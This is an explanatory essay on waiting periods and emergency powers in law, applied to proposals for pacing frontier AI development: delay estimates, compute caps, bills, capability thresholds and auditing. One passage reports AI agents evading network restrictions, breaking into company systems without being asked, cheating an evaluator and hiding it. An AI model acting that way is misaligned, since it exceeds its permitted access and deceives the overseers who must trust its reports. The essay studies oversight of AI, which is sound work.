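Merger law can do without a general emergency exception because mergers are rarely urgent. Governments facing a terrorist attack or an epidemic do need one, but it can easily outlast the danger.

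Ackerman (2004) suggests making emergency powers steadily harder to renew. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. The powers would then lapse unless a simple majority of legislators approved them for two or three months. Renewing them for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the next two-month renewal 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

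In a chamber of 100 members, any 21 could therefore end the emergency after about six months. The government could not let the emergency lapse and immediately declare another by simple majority, because the required vote would fall only gradually, on the same schedule. Ackerman expects the rule to restrain a president from the start, since a president who used the powers harshly would lose votes needed later.

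A fixed expiry date on emergency powers is a weaker limit if a simple majority can keep renewing them. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its founding, although each declaration could last no more than a year.

Legislators also need to know how the government is using its powers. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, another committee led by the opposition would have to publish a report within a year.

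Ackerman acknowledges the objection that officials with a convenient emergency procedure will use it for lesser crises. Countries with easier procedures declare more emergencies over natural disasters, which supports this concern. A minority could also block powers that were still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by simple majority but needs 60 percent for later extensions. During Covid-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster", which a minister could extend month by month under an ordinary law. It lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. The government may have had reasons other than avoiding the votes, since the disaster law gave it narrower powers. Still, a strict procedure does little to constrain officials who can use an easier one.

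Another safeguard is to have an emergency declared by someone other than the person who would act on it. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not choose himself, so declaring an emergency meant giving up power. Ackerman reports that none of about ninety dictators over three centuries exceeded the term. This record is encouraging, but the Senate also controlled the dictators' money, and Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the time limit. British banks now apply the same principle when they, rather than the hurried customer, decide whether to hold a suspicious payment.

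Officials can also publish how often they use an exception. We know that early merger approvals fell from 76 percent of requests to none because the merger agencies publish the figures in their annual reports. Such counts can show that officials have changed their behaviour, but someone still has to check whether each use was justified. Later reviews work only if they have consequences, and the court that dismissed the challenge to the EPA's steel rule could not impose any.

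### Quick to stop, slow to start

Emergency powers are less dangerous if they only allow people to stop something, as an order grounding aircraft does, rather than make any change they like, as Beanstalk's did. Anything new then has to go through the normal, slower procedure. This makes sense when stopping something is less harmful and easier to reverse than starting it. But a stop can still do harm, so it should lapse unless someone confirms it within a set time. Otherwise an official could ban a product indefinitely without a full review.

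Stopping can be the more dangerous choice, as it was when Chernobyl's operators pressed the shutdown button and when Knight Capital's engineers removed their new software. People may also react to a warning in ways that do more harm than the danger itself. In October 1995, British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots, though the risk remained small. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. Abortions in England and Wales rose by about 9 percent the following year.

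A better version of the rule would let operators quickly return to a state that people have tested and know to be safe, but make them move slowly to any other. Operators should practise shutting down a critical system before they need to, because an untested shutdown is also a new and risky change.

### A checklist for any waiting period

1. What could people learn or prepare during the wait that would change the decision?
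2. Does the clock start only when reviewers have the complete, final version?
3. Do the reviewers have enough staff, access and authority to act on what they find?
4. If they say nothing by the deadline, may the action go ahead, and is that the less harmful mistake?
5. Who can shorten or extend the wait, and is there a limit on extensions?
6. What may the applicant do in the meantime, and could that cause the same harm?
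7. Who declares an emergency, what does it allow, and when does it lapse?
8. Can people avoid the rule by acting early, staying below a threshold or using another procedure?
9. What harm builds up during the wait, and is it safe to stop?

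## What waiting periods are proposed for AI, and how much would they slow it?

The main waiting period proposed for AI in 2026 would make a company wait after training a new model before its researchers could use that model to build the next one. This is earlier than the wait for a drug company, which comes before it sells a product. The proposal targets *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same.

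### From a pause to a waiting period

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He thinks today's models would teach them far more.

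By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei made his own call in September, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. AI agents at OpenAI had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents got around network restrictions during training and testing, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

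The September essay proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two depended on other companies and governments.

### The proposed rule and Anthropic's version

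The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a broader system for pacing frontier models.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposed speed limit that takes the form of a waiting period. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve the capabilities of later frontier models until the period ended. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

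This wording restricts only the model's use in capability research. Safety researchers could work with it from the first day, and the company could sell it to customers. When the wait ended, capability researchers could start using the model unless the government stopped them. Amodei wants the government to have a separate power to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

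Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for capability research, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety and security work can continue during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), The Straits Times says the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 shows the pressure on companies that have to balance safety against investors' expectations. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time earlier that month.

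Anthropic also postponed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This is a one-off delay of at least six weeks rather than a waiting period, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. The company is using the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

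The OpenAI incident gives some idea of how long a useful wait would have to be. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A 14-day wait would have ended well before the audit, while a wait of 60 to 90 days might still have been in force. Neither would have prevented the incident, because it happened during training and testing, which the rule allows.

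### How much delay would a waiting period add?

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does. The group used its own model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

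Each 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the model they already have. If each new model makes research 25 percent faster than the last, researchers using the old model for 60 days do as much work as they would in 48 days with the new one, so they lose 12 days. If each new model doubles the speed of research, they lose 30. After five models, the total delay is 60 days in the first case and 150 in the second.

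The wait therefore slows progress more as AI does more of the research. A lab that finished a new model every month would always be using one about two generations old. This is why the estimated delay to the later milestone is about twice the delay to the earlier one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Postponing pretraining does so little in the model for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods until January, then use what they have learned in the postponed run. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the gap between American AI companies, which is rarely more than a few months. A delay can put a company behind its competitors without much changing when the race between them ends.

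Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model to a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The shorter wait produces 2.6 days of delay for each day of its length, and the longer one 2.1. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk.

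All of these figures are uncertain, and Lifland describes the group's estimates as medians of wide distributions. The estimates also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If developers had to wait only after a big jump in capability, the delay would be shorter.

Gan's economic model is a partial check, although it borrows several of the AI Futures Project's assumptions. In this model, a two-month wait delays the final milestone by roughly two and a half months. A 21-month wait delays it by only 12 months, because labs keep adding chips, which speeds up research whichever AI model the researchers use.

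### Caps, floors and ceilings

Governments could also slow AI research by limiting how labs use their *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run models. The main options differ in what a regulator would have to observe:

| Rule | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a model may help research | 60 to 90 days (Amodei) or nine months (AI Futures Project) | Which model capability researchers are using |
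| Research compute cap | A maximum share of compute for frontier research | How the lab classifies its use of chips |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | The same, and the published research |
| Monthly risk ceiling | At most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The AI Futures Project prefers a research compute cap to Amodei's plan to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more once AI has taken over the research, so the group wants both.

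In Gan's scenario, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A cap that cut the share of a lab's compute used for research from 50 percent to 12.5 percent would therefore halve its research speed. But the scenario also has compute doubling every six months, so after a year the lab would have as much research compute as before the cap. Its research would still be slower than without the cap, but the regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to stop the research from speeding up.

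Compute floors work similarly, since the floors in the table would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. These rules roughly fix how long each new capability is delayed, but the danger depends on how much progress safety researchers make in the meantime. A risk ceiling instead fixes the danger and lets the delay last as long as necessary.

The ceiling limits what people care about, but it is the hardest to enforce because nobody can measure a monthly risk of catastrophe. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for the total risk at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10 percent. Assessors whose estimates differ this much are unlikely to agree on whether a company's risk this month is above or below 1 percent.

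### Learning first and repeating the path later

Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be. The model covers the period between AI that automates all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. A lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment is

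(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × *e*⁻ˢ

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves both the danger of running each later model (state hazard) and the danger of advancing to it (step hazard).

The regulator wants to keep the combined hazard from three companies at or below about 5 percent a month. It also wants no capability to arrive more than twelve months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve the hazard almost six times.

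If the whole lab worked only on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether. The lab has at most 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the regulator allows. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could achieve all the halvings within that limit.

Gan proposes that a lab stop making its models more capable for a year and put all its compute into safety research, then follow its original full-speed development path a year late. Because the lab's compute quadruples during that year, following the path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety research.

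Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent if the lab goes at full speed and safety research is as productive as assumed. Customers would get nothing from the lab for two and a half years. They would lose only 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, because the later services are so much better and more plentiful, but a real company would have to survive the wait without revenue. If safety research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of learning is enough, and customers' smallest possible loss under the policy is 4.1 percent.

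Most of the important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They include the 18 months of development at full speed, the 75 percent risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up. The project also judged that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to achieve that reduction. The model also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. If those lessons don't carry over, a year of learning at the start achieves much less.

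Gan's figures give a rough idea of what a 60-to-90-day waiting period might achieve. Four extra months of ordinary safety research early in development would lower a 75 percent risk to about 63 percent, or to only about 69 percent if the research were half as productive. Even these figures are optimistic for a waiting period, because much of the delay it causes comes near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous. If development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

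### The lead over China

A waiting period in American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of such a lead, but probably not all of it unless the true lead is at the low end of these estimates.

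Amodei thinks the United States can accept this delay, especially if it also tightens controls on exports of advanced chips. He opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Lifland objects that a delay no longer than the American lead would be too short to make AI safe. His group thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That would probably require an agreement with China. The group would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

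Häggström's criticism is harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's commitment is like slowing down to 85.

The value of a four-month wait depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If a year or two of work would solve most of the problem, as Amodei suggests, four months is a meaningful share of the time needed. If the work will take a decade, the wait changes little by itself, though it could give companies practice with a rule that governments might later extend. Lifland's group supports the waiting period partly for this reason, and would make it longer.

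### Bills in Congress and California

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would hold back:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so a model would be delayed only if the regulator decided to block it.
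- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. This is a gate before release, and on that description a company could still use an unapproved model in its own research.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

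The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, but 18 months is as long as the whole period of rapid development in Gan's scenario.

A California bill would apply sooner, from 1 April 2027. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. It would combine a research compute cap with a waiting period. For a set time after last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to make significant improvements to how the developer designs or trains frontier models. During that time, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security.

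The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could "quite optimistically" delay AI progress by a year or so. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that it will come too late. One of the group's forecasters thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by May 2027, a month after the rules would start.

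### Which models would have to wait?

A rule for "significantly more capable" models needs a way to identify them. SB 27 covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is fairly easy to check, but training methods keep improving. Lifland and colleagues believe that a new model just below the threshold may already be better than the larger, older models a lab would have to use during a wait of several months. Developers could then avoid the wait by doing their research with smaller models, much as American companies merged with competitors more often once small deals no longer had to be reported.

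Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should measure capability more directly, using a model's *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Companies would use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would also agree on a limit that none of them would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

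*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

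Companies can't yet compare these scores. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict and the score look better. An outside body could fix both problems by testing every model on the same hidden text and scoring predictions per word instead of per piece.

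A more serious problem is that perplexity is measured on the pretrained model, which later training can improve a great deal. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score. But Anthropic's internal capability index rates GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5, because OpenAI trained o1 further by rewarding good answers. A waiting period based on perplexity alone would have let OpenAI's researchers use o1 immediately. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more of this later training, which might be more dangerous.

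Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this loophole from models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of public models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If that also holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

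annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait. A new version would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than that earlier model, even if it was only slightly better than the version before it. A company could not avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, just as the FAA counts earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. The developer would decide at first whether its model was covered and pay a penalty if it got this wrong. Somebody would still have to choose the tests and say what "substantially" means.

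### Who would check?

A regulator would need to know which version of a model a lab is using and when its waiting period began. Under annawang's plan, the developer files a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with an auditor before the wait starts. Any change to the model's weights would change the hash. The auditor can later compare it with the model that researchers are using and count the days, without holding a copy of the weights. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90.

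A hash doesn't show what people used the model for, which matters more under Amodei's version than under annawang's. Amodei would let safety researchers use the new model freely, so it would be running on the company's computers throughout the wait. If an engineer asked it to speed up a program that both safety and capability teams rely on, an evaluator would have to decide whether that counted as capability research. annawang would ban all internal use except safety testing and further training of the same model. That rule is easier to check because any other use breaks it, but it would also stop people from using the new model to improve security or invent better safety methods.

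annawang's plan also includes a narrow emergency exception. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that was already causing damage, and a public body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision.

Evaluators with the same access as employees could read logs and interview staff, which would make either rule easier to enforce. Anthropic has agreed to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under SB 27, the regulator would have to rely on developers' own reports of their compute until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, when independent verification becomes mandatory and the regulator gains the power to audit them. Developers could also choose how to count their compute. The maximum fine for each day of a violation would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is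 greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

A company might also legally avoid the waiting period. Under SB 27, a start-up could pay to use a new model for AI research immediately. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the company that built the model.

### Who could say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, issue warnings or publish their findings, but can't stop anything. If METR found a serious fault on the tenth day of Anthropic's wait, Anthropic would still decide what happened on the fifteenth day.

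OpenAI's commitments have the same weakness. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside body to verify the pause or oversee future limits.

The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, because it would let the government block both the internal use and the release of a model. But officials might use that power badly, or companies might influence how they use it. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping regulation to suit themselves.

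Amodei has an interest in the rules, but a waiting period is an odd way to protect a leading company. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and the developer with the most capable model would lose most by having to wait to use it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the federal law. The charge that he is protecting Anthropic is more plausible for compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Their costs would weigh more heavily on a company that had only just reached the frontier than on Anthropic, which already works with METR.

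Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company begin on its own by naming the people who can stop a model and publishing how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. They would later give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a model. The two published times would also help an agency decide how long a waiting period should be. If a lab builds a new model every two months but needs three months to check it, a 60-day wait will end before the checks do.
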